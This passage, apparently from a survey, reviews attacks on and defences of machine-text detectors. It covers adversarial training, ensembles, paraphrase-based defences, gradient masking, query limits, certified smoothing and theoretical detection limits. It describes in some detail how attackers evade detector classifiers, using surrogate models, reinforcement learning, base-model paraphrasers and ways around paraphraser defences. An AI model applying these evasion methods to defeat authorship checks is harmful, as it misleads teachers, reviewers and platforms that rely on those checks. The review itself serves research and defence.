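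The toy detector z = 4a − 2b gives "utilise" a z of 4 and "use" a z of −5, so an attacker replaces "utilise" with "use". In adversarial training, the defender labels the altered text "machine" and trains the detector on it. The detector's loss on this text is 5.0, and one training step of size 1 moves the weights from 4 and −2 to about 3.0 and −1.5. This raises z for "use" to −3.8 and lowers z for "utilise" to 3.0. With enough steps the weights might reach 1 and 3, and the detector would then flag "utilise", "employ" and "use". But it would also flag human text that contains "use". Adversarial training therefore works only if the altered text still differs from human writing in a way the detector can pick up.

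Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for real text, because A(x) contains too many versions. The defender instead runs a particular attack, which may miss versions that a better attack would find. The defender must repeat this search for many texts, and again whenever the weights change, so speed matters more to a defender than to most attackers. Yoo and Qi designed A2T to make this search faster. The defender always has the detector's gradient, even if the operator hides it from everyone else.

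Moving the embeddings a short distance along the gradient takes less compute than searching for real words. Li and colleagues tested two training methods that move embeddings this way on their XLM-RoBERTa detector. Attacks succeeded on 42.9% of texts on average after one and 48.3% after the other, compared with 45.2% without any defence. An attack on images can make such small shifts, but an attack on text has to jump to another token's embedding, which is probably why the methods didn't help.

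### Ten rounds of HMGC

Zhou and colleagues alternated between attack and training for ten rounds. In each round they ran HMGC against the current version of the detector, added 80% of the results to its training data, and used the other 20% for testing. The attack could therefore adapt to each new detector, which makes this a harder test than training once and rerunning old attacks.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the false-positive rates in the next table. These are calculated from the detection rate and the paper's "AUROC", which, as in the main experiment, seems to be the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts not flagged, both at one threshold.

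| Round | Fall in detection | Human texts flagged (implied) | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 2% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 98.3% | 8% | 15.1 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 8% | 21.0 |
| 4 | 67.4% | 7% | 26.4 |
| 5 | 40.8% | 7% | 30.4 |
| 6 | 21.3% | 12% | 32.3 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 10% | 33.1 |
| 8 | 9.5% | 10% | 33.4 |
| 9 | 12.2% | 6% | 33.2 |
| 10 | 14.9% | 11% | 32.0 |

The first two rounds of training barely helped. The detector then improved quickly until about the seventh round, when it had trained on about 50,000 attacked texts. After that, the attack still worked on 10% to 15% of texts, but each attempt took more than three times as long as at the start.

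Zhou and colleagues consider the final detector impractical because it still misses more than 10% of attacked texts. The rise in the implied false-positive rate, from about 2% to about 10%, is a stronger objection because it means that part of the improvement came from flagging more texts of every kind. A fairer test would reset the threshold after each round to keep the false-positive rate constant. All ten rounds also used the same attack, so they don't show how the detector would perform against a different one.

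### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Hu, Chen and Ho's RADAR (2023) was an early detector built by adversarial training. They trained a paraphraser to lower the detector's score and the detector to recognise the paraphrases, with each adapting to the other. RADAR resists ordinary paraphrasing, even when the texts are paraphrased repeatedly, as Cheng and colleagues found. Their guided paraphrases still evaded it.

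Li and colleagues compared RADAR with several other training methods. The next table gives success rates for four attacks. The detectors in the second and third rows were trained partly on a fixed set of altered texts.

| Training | Mixed small edits | Paraphrasing | Added typos | GREATER's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.7% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 96.6% |
| On edited texts | 4.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 87.1% |
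| On paraphrased texts | 32.3% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 84.3% |
| RADAR | 18.8% | 2.1% | 41.5% | 71.0% |
| GREATER's detector | 8.9% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 46.1% |

Training on edited texts protected the detector against edits but much less against paraphrasing. Training on paraphrases had the opposite effect. RADAR was the best of the five against paraphrasing but missed 41.5% of texts with added typos.

Li and colleagues trained GREATER's detector, shown in the last row, alongside the attack of the same name. At each step they updated the attacker first, used it to produce an altered version x′ of each machine text x, and then updated the detector to lower −ln p(x) − ln p(x′). The attacker started weak and improved, so the detector trained on easy examples before hard ones.

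Li and colleagues tested the detector on 16 attacks, one of them in two versions, and report an average success rate of 5.5%. That average includes GREATER's own attack, which the detector was trained against and which still succeeded on 46.1% of texts. Without it, the average would be 3.0%. An attacker can choose which attack to use, so the 46.1% is a better guide to the detector's security than the average. Training halved the success rate of GREATER's attack and tripled its number of queries per text, from 63 to 191. The detector was the most resistant to this attack of all the defences compared.

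The abstract understates GREATER's lead over its best rival, OUTFOX. It reports an improvement of 0.67 percentage points over OUTFOX's average attack success rate of 6.2%. But OUTFOX relies on a closed language model, so Li and colleagues could not run six of the strongest attacks on it. On the attacks run against both detectors, GREATER's average was 1.8%. However, these figures exclude human texts, so attacks would have a success rate of zero against a detector that flagged everything.

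The results also depend on how many queries the attacker gets during training and on the underlying language model. Allowing more queries cut the success rate of paraphrasing from 10.8% to 3.5%. When Li and colleagues applied the same training to seven other models, the share of texts on which paraphrasing succeeded ranged from 1.7% for a large XLM-RoBERTa to 43.4% for a version of the much smaller ALBERT.

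### Two rewriters trained the same way

A detector retrained to resist one attack can still fail against another copy of the same attack. Meng and colleagues retrained a detector of machine-written news on 200 texts from a GradEscape rewriter, and that rewriter's evasion rate fell to 11.0%. But a second GradEscape rewriter, which differed only through the randomness of its training, evaded the retrained detector with 71.2% of its texts.

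The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognise patterns in the first rewriter's output. The maximum in the defender's problem should cover every rewriter an attacker could train, but the 200 examples came from only one. An attacker who trained a rewriter against the updated detector might do better still. A defender also has to collect the examples first, which means some attacks must already have succeeded.

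In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained on texts that the paraphraser DIPPER had rewritten once also worked well on texts it had rewritten twice. Adding the twice-rewritten texts to the training data brought little further gain. Training on one round of paraphrasing can therefore protect against a second round by the same paraphraser, though Meng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a different one could still evade detection.

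Training on varied alterations doesn't guarantee success either. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained one detector on 18 kinds of alteration, from typos to paraphrases, plus mixtures of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.7% of texts with invisible characters but only 51.2% of paraphrased texts and 48.8% of texts with mixed changes to whole sentences. A detector without this training had caught 94.3% of unaltered texts. The training had included all these attacks, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low rates. Paraphrasing may remove more of the evidence than small edits do.

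Teja and colleagues' second detector converts each text to a standard form, measures how far the original differs from it, and uses these measurements along with the text itself. It caught 85.4% of paraphrased texts and 82.6% of those with mixed sentence changes. However, only about 109 of the collection's 1,087 human texts were in the test set, so a single human text determines where the 1% threshold lies. Teja and colleagues leave attacks that try to keep the measured differences small to future work. The detector might also penalise people with untidy writing if it treats a large difference as a sign of an attack.

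### The effect on ordinary texts

Training on attacked texts can make a detector worse at its original task. *MASH* reports that retraining a RoBERTa detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 of MASH's own rewrites cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero in most subject areas, but lowered accuracy on unattacked texts. The training set contained no unaltered machine texts, which may explain the lower accuracy. GREATER avoids this gap by including both the original and the altered version of each text in its training loss.

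When labelled examples are scarce, training on attacked texts can also improve ordinary detection. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, an ordinary RoBERTa detector trained on 32 examples caught 84.4% of machine texts in the DetectRL benchmark at a false-positive rate of 1%. RADAR's training method raised this to 97.9%, and the paper's own method raised it to almost 100%. With 128 examples, the ordinary detector reached 98.5%, so the two methods lost most of their advantage. The test texts were probably mostly unattacked, since Binoculars caught 75.5% of them, close to the 73% it caught on unedited DetectRL texts in Shill and Nandi's study.

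### Combining several detectors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors, which would be a strong defence if their mistakes were independent. Suppose that each of three detectors misses 60% of attacked texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and that the operator flags a text if any detector does. Only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of attacked texts would then pass, but the false-positive rate would rise to almost 3%.

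In practice the detectors' mistakes overlap, and Meng and colleagues found that averaging three detectors only halved GradEscape's evasion rate on ChatGPT's answers. The attacker had trained a surrogate on the ensemble's outputs, and an average of three detectors is still one function that a surrogate can copy. An attacker can also train against several detectors at once, as Ranganath and Ramesh did with StealthRL. A more varied ensemble, such as one that includes detectors trained on different texts, might do better, but an attacker can train against that too.

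### Paraphrasing every text before scoring it

Meng and colleagues propose a different defence, based on the detectors described earlier that they trained on rephrased texts. The operator uses the same language model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite every incoming text, then runs the detector on the rewrite. The attacker therefore does not control the wording that reaches the detector.

This cut evasion rates to below 20% on the news articles and below 10% on the other collections, except for GradEscape on research abstracts. But these detectors are also less accurate on texts that nobody has attacked, and the next table separates the two kinds of error:

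| Collection | Human texts flagged, before | After | Machine texts missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 14.8% | 64.3% | 1.6% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Research abstracts | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 3.4% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The false positives make the low evasion rates less impressive. A program that flagged 64.3% of all news articles at random would have an evasion rate of 35.7%. The defence does better than that, but it would be useless for news. On ChatGPT's answers and the Wikipedia introductions, an operator would have to raise the threshold to reduce false positives, and more attacked texts would then pass. Only on the abstracts did the defence cause few false positives, and there GradEscape still evaded detection more than 10% of the time.

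Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing texts before scoring them made detection worse. They took 100 human and 100 machine texts from RAID, had a model paraphrase each one five times, and scored the paraphrases with Fast-DetectGPT. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. On machine texts that DIPPER had already rewritten, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77. The average score of machine texts fell from 4.56 to −0.50 and the average for human texts fell from −0.24 to −1.68, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser overwrites the evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote the original.

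The two studies are compatible. Both found that paraphrasing removes useful evidence along with the attacker's changes. Meng and colleagues trained their detectors on paraphrased texts, so the detectors could use whatever evidence remained, whereas Fast-DetectGPT has no training stage and couldn't adjust to the paraphrasing. Shill and Nandi also tested an attack that hadn't lowered the AUROC, so there was no drop in performance for the defence to reverse.

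An operator can't protect an existing commercial detector by paraphrasing every text before checking it. In a test by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged 94.3% of human essays after a language model had rewritten them while keeping the content. Flagging such rewrites is reasonable for a detector of machine-written prose, but if every text were paraphrased first, nearly all human writers would be wrongly flagged.

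### Is a defence safe if gradients cannot pass through it?

Meng and colleagues argue that their defence holds even against an attacker who knows both the paraphraser and the detector. The paraphraser outputs real words and may split text into different tokens from the detector's, so the attacker can't use soft embeddings to pass the gradient back through it. This makes gradient-based attacks harder, but it doesn't necessarily mean the system makes fewer mistakes.

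If the toy detector from the HotFlip example returned only its verdict, HotFlip couldn't use the gradient to choose swaps. The verdict doesn't change when an embedding moves slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the three swaps that took z from 2.4 to −0.1 would still produce a text that passes. A defence that hides the detector's errors in this way without correcting them is called gradient masking.

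*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that image researchers had often mistaken gradient masking for robustness. The paper examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step without a usable gradient, the attackers ran that step normally in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the step's output was close to its input, they could use the identity function as the approximation. Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

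They also say that gradient masking is likely if attacks that don't use the gradient do better than attacks that do, or if random search finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is flawed.

These techniques suggest several ways past a paraphraser. An attacker could compute gradients as if the paraphraser returned its input unchanged, but this is a crude approximation because a rewrite can reorder words and change how many there are. It is simpler to train a surrogate on the whole system's verdicts. The surrogate contains no paraphraser, so gradients pass through it freely. Reinforcement learning is another option, since it needs only the system's final score. Meng and colleagues report neither of these last two attacks against the paraphraser. They did test their ensemble against a surrogate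 trained on its outputs, so their comparison of the two defences is biased in the paraphraser's favour.

Defences tend to look strong until someone adapts an attack to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. Most of the original papers had already tested an adapted attack, but those attacks were too weak or missed the part of the defence that mattered. Their paper deals mainly with images, where an attacker can make many small changes. Text gives an attacker fewer options, so text defences may not fail as often. They still need to be tested against adapted attacks, because older attacks don't show how well a defence resists an attacker who knows about it.

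### Hiding scores, limiting queries and adding randomness

A simpler measure is to return only the detector's verdict, without a score. This stops attacks that need scores, but not GREATER, HQA, or GradEscape with a surrogate, and it doesn't correct any of the detector's errors.

Limiting queries works better, because every attack that uses feedback has to query the detector. If each account may check 50 texts a day, collecting the 2,000 verdicts used to build GradEscape's surrogate takes one account 40 days, or 40 accounts one day. Charging for queries has a similar effect. Pangram 4's programming interface costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector* (2026). At that price, 2,000 verdicts on 300-word texts cost $300, about 30 times what Meng and colleagues paid for theirs, and GREATER's 63 queries on one such text would cost about $9. A spammer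 can afford $300, and many students can afford $9. Query limits also do nothing against attacks that work without feedback, such as GREATER's attack through a surrogate alone, which had a 69% success rate.

An operator can also make the detector random, for example by scoring a different random half of the sentences each time. This makes the scores noisy, but an attacker can cut the noise to a fifth by averaging 25 queries. Randomness can also help an attacker who can resubmit the same text. If a text passes 30% of the time, the chance that it passes at least once in five submissions is 83%. The operator could prevent this by letting the text determine the random choice, so that the same text always gets the same score. But the detector is then a fixed function again, and an attacker can search for a text that passes, as with any other fixed detector.

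These measures can still help an operator who faces many casual attackers, because they make attacks slower or more expensive. The benefit lasts only as long as the secrecy or the limit does, so a test of the detector's robustness should give the attacker full access to the detector.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Certified robustness avoids the cycle of new defences and new attacks by proving that no change to the text within some limit can alter the verdict. The usual method is randomised smoothing, in which the operator makes many random variations of the text, classifies each one, and takes the most common verdict. The final verdict therefore barely depends on any one variation.

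*Text-CRS* (2023) sets out the standard guarantee for inputs made of continuous numbers. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ leaves the most common label with probability at least p₁ and the runner-up with at most p₂. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 1.28σ. Words don't change by continuous amounts, so methods for text use other kinds of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with others of similar meaning.

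*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random, and here the guarantee is easy to derive. Let the operator delete each token independently with probability d. Suppose the attacker edits r tokens. Compare the original and the altered text under the same random deletions. With probability dʳ, the deletions remove all r edited tokens, and what remains of the two texts is identical. The detector must then give both the same verdict. In the worst case it passes the altered text in every other sample. If it flags a share q of the original's samples, it still flags at least

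q − (1 − dʳ)

of the altered text's samples. The majority verdict stays "machine" as long as this is above one half.

For example, let d = 0.9 and q = 0.99. With six edits, dʳ is 0.53, and the detector flags at least 52% of samples. With seven edits, the lower limit falls to 47%, which is less than half, so the guarantee no longer holds. The next table applies the formula to a 300-token passage.

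| Tokens deleted | Tokens left, on average | Edits guaranteed if q = 0.99 | Edits guaranteed if q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 99% | 3 | 66 | 50 |

A guarantee that covers more edits requires deleting more of the text, but a detector can't be right 99% of the time from three random words. GREATER's attack changed 7.3% of the tokens in texts that averaged 623 tokens, or about 45 tokens per text. To cover that many edits with q = 0.99, the operator would have to delete 98.5% of the text and judge authorship from the remaining nine or so tokens. A paraphraser or GradEscape can change every sentence, which is far more than any useful guarantee could cover.

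The certificate guarantees only that edits within the limit won't change the verdict. If the detector wrongly flags a person's essay, it will still flag the essay after such edits. Smoothing is also slow, because the operator must run the detector on many samples of each text to estimate q with confidence.

Smoothing can still help against attacks its guarantee doesn't cover. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CERT-ED cut the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 15.7%, second only to GREATER among the defences tested against every attack. Text-CRS cut it to 22.3%. Against CERT-ED, paraphrasing still succeeded on 32.1% of texts and GREATER's attack on 62.2%. Both attacks make more edits than the guarantee covers.

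### How companies train on rewritten text

Companies that sell detectors face attacks from customers of "humanizers". In 2025, Pangram Labs examined 19 of these tools in its DAMAGE project and ranked the quality of their output. The company then added the better rewrites to its detector's training data. Pangram published the following detection rates.

| Detector | Machine texts caught | Humanized texts caught |
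|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| Pangram, before retraining | 100.0% | 73.1% |
| Pangram, after retraining | 100.0% | 93.7% |

Retraining cut Pangram's miss rate on humanized texts from 27% to 6% without lowering its detection rate on ordinary machine text. The table doesn't include false positives, so it can't show whether the retrained detector mistakes more human writing for machine text. The GPTZero figure comes from a competitor and is for a version nearly two years old.

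The audit also found that the more fluent a tool's output was, the more likely Pangram's detector was to catch it (Pangram, 2025). Output from tools that insert spacing and punctuation errors or swap single words for synonyms was harder to detect but read badly. The fluent tools are themselves language models, which may leave traces of their own. If more fluent output were generally easier to detect, an attacker would have to choose between evading the detector and producing good prose.

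Pangram says that version 3.3 was three times better than its predecessor at catching text from models instructed to evade detection in the company's internal tests. Version 3.3 also flagged slightly more human texts that had been through Google Translate. Glickenhaus and colleagues describe Pangram 4 as more robust to attacks than Pangram 3. According to company figures reported by The Decoder, Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers.

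Independent results look quite different. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran passages averaging 180 words through one commercial tool, version 11 of Undetectable AI. Pangram's average score on the passages from 2023–2025 fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, so it classified most of them as human-written. The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, perhaps partly because many of the scores were close to zero. The rewritten passages had fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary, much like SHADE's output. Some of the loss of variety occurred because the rewritten passages were longer.

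These results can't come from the same test conditions. If 13 tools contributed equally and Pangram caught 98.83% of the texts overall, it caught at least 84.8% of the texts from each tool, so a tool that nearly always evades detection can't have been among them. The academic study may have used an older detector, a newer version of the tool or a harder kind of text. In any of these cases, the company's average is a poor guide to how well the detector will do against the tool a particular attacker picks.

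Humanizers built on base models also weaken the link between fluency and detection. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram judged most text from base models to be human, though they caught text from the chat versions of the same models. The team then lightly trained base models to paraphrase and ran each text through them several times. This attack worked with models from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and at a given level of evasion it preserved meaning better than the other attacks they tested. It uses no gradient, score or verdict from the detector, so hiding these would not stop it. A company could add such paraphrases to its detector's training data, as Pangram did with the output of 19 humanizers. But attackers can also train new paraphrasers, and GradEscape's second rewriter shows that training a detector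 on one rewriter's output may do little to help it catch another's.

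## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Retraining can correct a detector's errors only where machine text still differs from human text. If a model produced every possible text exactly as often as people do, no detector could beat guessing. Researchers measure how far a model's distribution of text is from the human one with the total variation distance (TV).

### Total variation distance

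Suppose that a text is a single word, which people and a model choose with these probabilities:

| Word | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilise | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| employ | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| use | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

TV is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ Σ |P_machine(x) − P_human(x)|

Here it is 0.4. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no text can come from both sources.

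The best detector flags a text if the model is more likely to write it than a person is. In the example it flags only "utilise", which gives a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The gap between these rates equals the TV, and no other rule gives a larger gap. Flagging "employ" as well, for instance, would add more false positives than correct detections. For every detector and threshold, therefore:

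detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If human and machine texts are equally common, a detector's average error is at least (1 − TV)/2, or 30% in the example. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to this minimum but not below it.

### The bound on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC:

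AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. Under the inequality, the curve can't rise above a line that starts at a height of TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The region above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. The whole square has an area of 1, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which gives the formula.

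| TV | Best detector's AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 to 0.995 | 91% |

The upper AUROC figures come from the formula. The lower ones are (1 + TV)/2, which the best detector always reaches. In the one-word example, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.82, but the best detector's AUROC is only 0.70. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution they can construct a machine distribution that reaches the upper figure, but other machine distributions may not reach it.

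The last column applies a stricter standard. A TV of 0.5 allows a respectable AUROC, but even the best detector would miss about half of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector's measured results also set a minimum for the TV. For example, in tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 detected about 97% of the machine texts with no false positives, which implies a TV of about 0.97 or more between the human and machine texts. A detector's failure proves much less, because a better detector might succeed on the same texts.

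Critics of the bound object that language models choose words with pseudorandom numbers, which a program computes from a starting value. The model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A detector that tried every starting value could recognise nearly all of the model's output, so the true TV is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that this search would take far too long. They prove that the bound still holds for practical detectors, with a negligible correction, if the TV is calculated as though the numbers were truly random.

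### Longer texts and more samples

A low total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text for one passage does not rule out detection if there is more text to examine. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account, where a detector can use many posts from the same source.

Suppose 55% of a model's sentences contain a comma, compared with 45% of people's, and there is no other difference. If the sentences are independent, the best detector counts the sentences with commas.

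| Sentences | TV | Best detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

A 300-word essay has about 20 sentences. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the detector would catch about 6% of machine-written essays of that length and 95% of machine-written texts with 400 sentences.

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed for an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

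ln(1/(1 − A)) / TV²

With a total variation distance of 0.01 per sentence instead of 0.1, the detector would need about 100 times as many sentences. That many sentences, times some constant, is always enough. The paper describes it as the number the best detector requires, but some differences can be found with fewer.

For example, suppose a model writes one essay in ten in a style that no person uses, and the other nine exactly as a person would. The total variation distance (TV) between one essay from the model and one from a person is 0.1. Thirty essays from this model will include at least one in the odd style 96% of the time, so 30 essays are enough to identify most such sources without false positives. But making a single essay longer doesn't help, because nine essays in ten contain no evidence at any length.

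The second half of this example violates the assumption that the sentences are independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several essays to give the detector more data. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their own result to dependent sentences and find that stronger dependence requires more sentences. But the extension assumes that a text divides into independent groups, such as passages on different topics. If one choice of style affects the whole document, there are no such groups. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero.

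In practice, longer passages seem easier to detect. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Automatic paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer passages.

In another of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two independent passages. If 0.73 had been the best possible result for one passage, the TV could have been at most 0.46. The TV for two passages could then be at most 1 − (1 − 0.46)² = 0.71, which limits the AUROC to 0.96, below the observed 0.97. So either the classifier missed evidence in single passages, or the test with pairs was easier for some other reason.

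Some sentences in a machine text may also provide no evidence of its origin. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found some identical sentences in human and machine texts, and mention stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter". They model a machine text in which a share α of the sentences follows the human distribution. If the sentences are independent, the number needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², which is four when α is one half. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives limits on the TV of longer texts that depend on α in the same way.

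### More than one kind of human writing

The calculations so far treat human writing as one distribution, although people write differently. Garland asks what happens if some students' writing is close to a model's. Suppose the writing of 10% of students is within a TV of 0.05 of the model's, and the detector catches 80% of machine texts. By the inequality above, those students have a false-positive rate of at least 75%, which adds at least 7.5 percentage points to the average for all students. If the university wants no student to face a rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts.

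Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and they don't fit the best recent results. With a detection rate of 97%, the same group of students would raise the average false-positive rate above 9%, but Desai and colleagues measured a rate of zero. Either such writers are rarer than in the example or those datasets contain too few of them.

Texts that people and models write together don't fit the calculation either. Dycke and colleagues distinguish definitions of machine text based on who wrote the words from those based on whether the words resemble human writing. Each definition puts different texts in the "machine" class, so each gives a different TV.

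### A limit on detection or a weakness in one detector?

A gradient attack exploits the errors of one fixed detector, so it can work even when a perfect detector exists. Suppose that people write only texts with an even number of words, and a model writes only texts with an odd number. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 1, and a detector that counts words never makes a mistake. Suppose another detector flags the word "utilise" instead. An attacker can fool it by changing "utilise" to "use", which leaves the number of words odd and the TV at 1.

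The detector that HMGC targeted made so few errors before the attack that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text must have been at least 0.99. The attack's success shows a serious weakness in this detector, but it is almost no evidence about the best possible one.

An attack changes the distribution of machine text, so it can change that text's total variation distance (TV) from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues apply their bound to the TV between paraphrased text and human writing. An attack makes detection harder for every detector only if it lowers the TV. Some attacks can raise the TV, for example by adding misspellings that people rarely make.

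StealthRL, for instance, lowered Binoculars' AUROC to 0.055. Reversing Binoculars' scores would therefore give an AUROC of 0.945, which is possible only if the TV is at least 0.67. Sadasivan and colleagues' own paraphrasing attack cut the detection rate of the larger version of OpenAI's detector from 100% to 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which still implies a TV of at least 0.59.

A high total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text doesn't make a detector secure, since an attacker can look for new errors after each update. If the TV is only 0.1, even the best detector would miss at least 89% of unaltered machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, so attackers would have little need to alter them.

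Some theoretical work considers attackers who try to lower the TV itself. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rewriting, guided by examples of human writing, can bring machine text as close to the human distribution as the attacker likes. The proof makes strong assumptions: each sentence has a fixed list of acceptable phrasings, the order of the sentences never changes, and a single number describes how people choose among the phrasings on every subject. If real writing is more complicated, the rewritten text will settle into a different distribution, which a detector might learn to recognise.

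### Have better models come closer to human writing?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because the output of more advanced models will have a smaller TV from human text. They tested this by comparing the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text the models were trained on. Comparing whole texts directly would have required far too much data, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger.

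This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting words into groups hides differences between words in the same group, so the true TV could be much higher than the estimate and may not have fallen when the estimate did. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict human text, which a larger model should do better.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection a "transient phenomenon" because language models are trained to match human writing. That is true of base models, but developers then train chat models to give answers that people find helpful, which is a different goal and seems to leave a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that this later training moves a model's text away from human writing, which may explain why detectors often miss text from base models.

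Tests on unaltered text showed that the best commercial detectors still catch most text from recent chat models, although the rate depends on the task. Dhingra and Pruthi reported a 77% detection rate for Pangram 4 on Claude Opus 5's answers to creative, medical and other prompts. That figure averages the share of each answer that Pangram attributed to AI, so it isn't directly comparable with rates that count whole texts.

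Asking a chat model to write like an ordinary person doesn't reliably remove the style. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated particular authors, and GPTZero never classified more than 55% of a model's texts as human. The figure was often below 20% and was close to zero for GPT-4o.

Studies differ on whether text from newer models is harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used chat models as detectors and found that the newest generators were somewhat harder to detect. For one generation of detectors, accuracy fell from about 62% on older generators to 58% on the newest, but newer detectors were better overall. *LLMTrace* (2025) found the opposite trend for one of its trained detectors, whose F1 score rose by about 0.11 with each year of a generator's release date. The paper attributes this mainly to the detector's training data, which included few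 texts from small, older models. Shill and Nandi also found that Binoculars had far more trouble with an older open model than with ChatGPT.

Further training on human writing can make a model's writing more like it. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that people distinguished human tweets from AI tweets with 61.2% accuracy when the AI tweets came from an ordinary model. Accuracy fell to 53.9%, close to guessing, after the researchers fine-tuned the model on human posts. A model's resemblance to human writing therefore depends on what its developers train it to do, as well as on how capable it is.

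## How far can detection be relied on as a safeguard?

A detector's flag can start a misconduct case against a student or get a research paper rejected before anyone reviews it. Whether the detector is accurate enough depends on those consequences, on how common machine-written text is among the texts it checks, and on whether writers have a reason to evade it.

### Universities

Teachers took up detectors quickly. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used one regularly. But AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that US universities are now turning away from them.

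Many of the official notices concern the AI detector in Turnitin, a service that also checks student work for plagiarism. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. Curtin University ended the feature on all its campuses from 1 January 2026, according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). The University of the Free State in South Africa has dropped it too, according to The Citizen's *UFS scraps AI detection tools in major academic integrity shift*.

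Universities sometimes drop Turnitin for reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University let its Turnitin contract lapse in June 2026, mainly because new terms gave the company a permanent licence to develop products, including AI, from student papers. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* describes a similar dispute in England.

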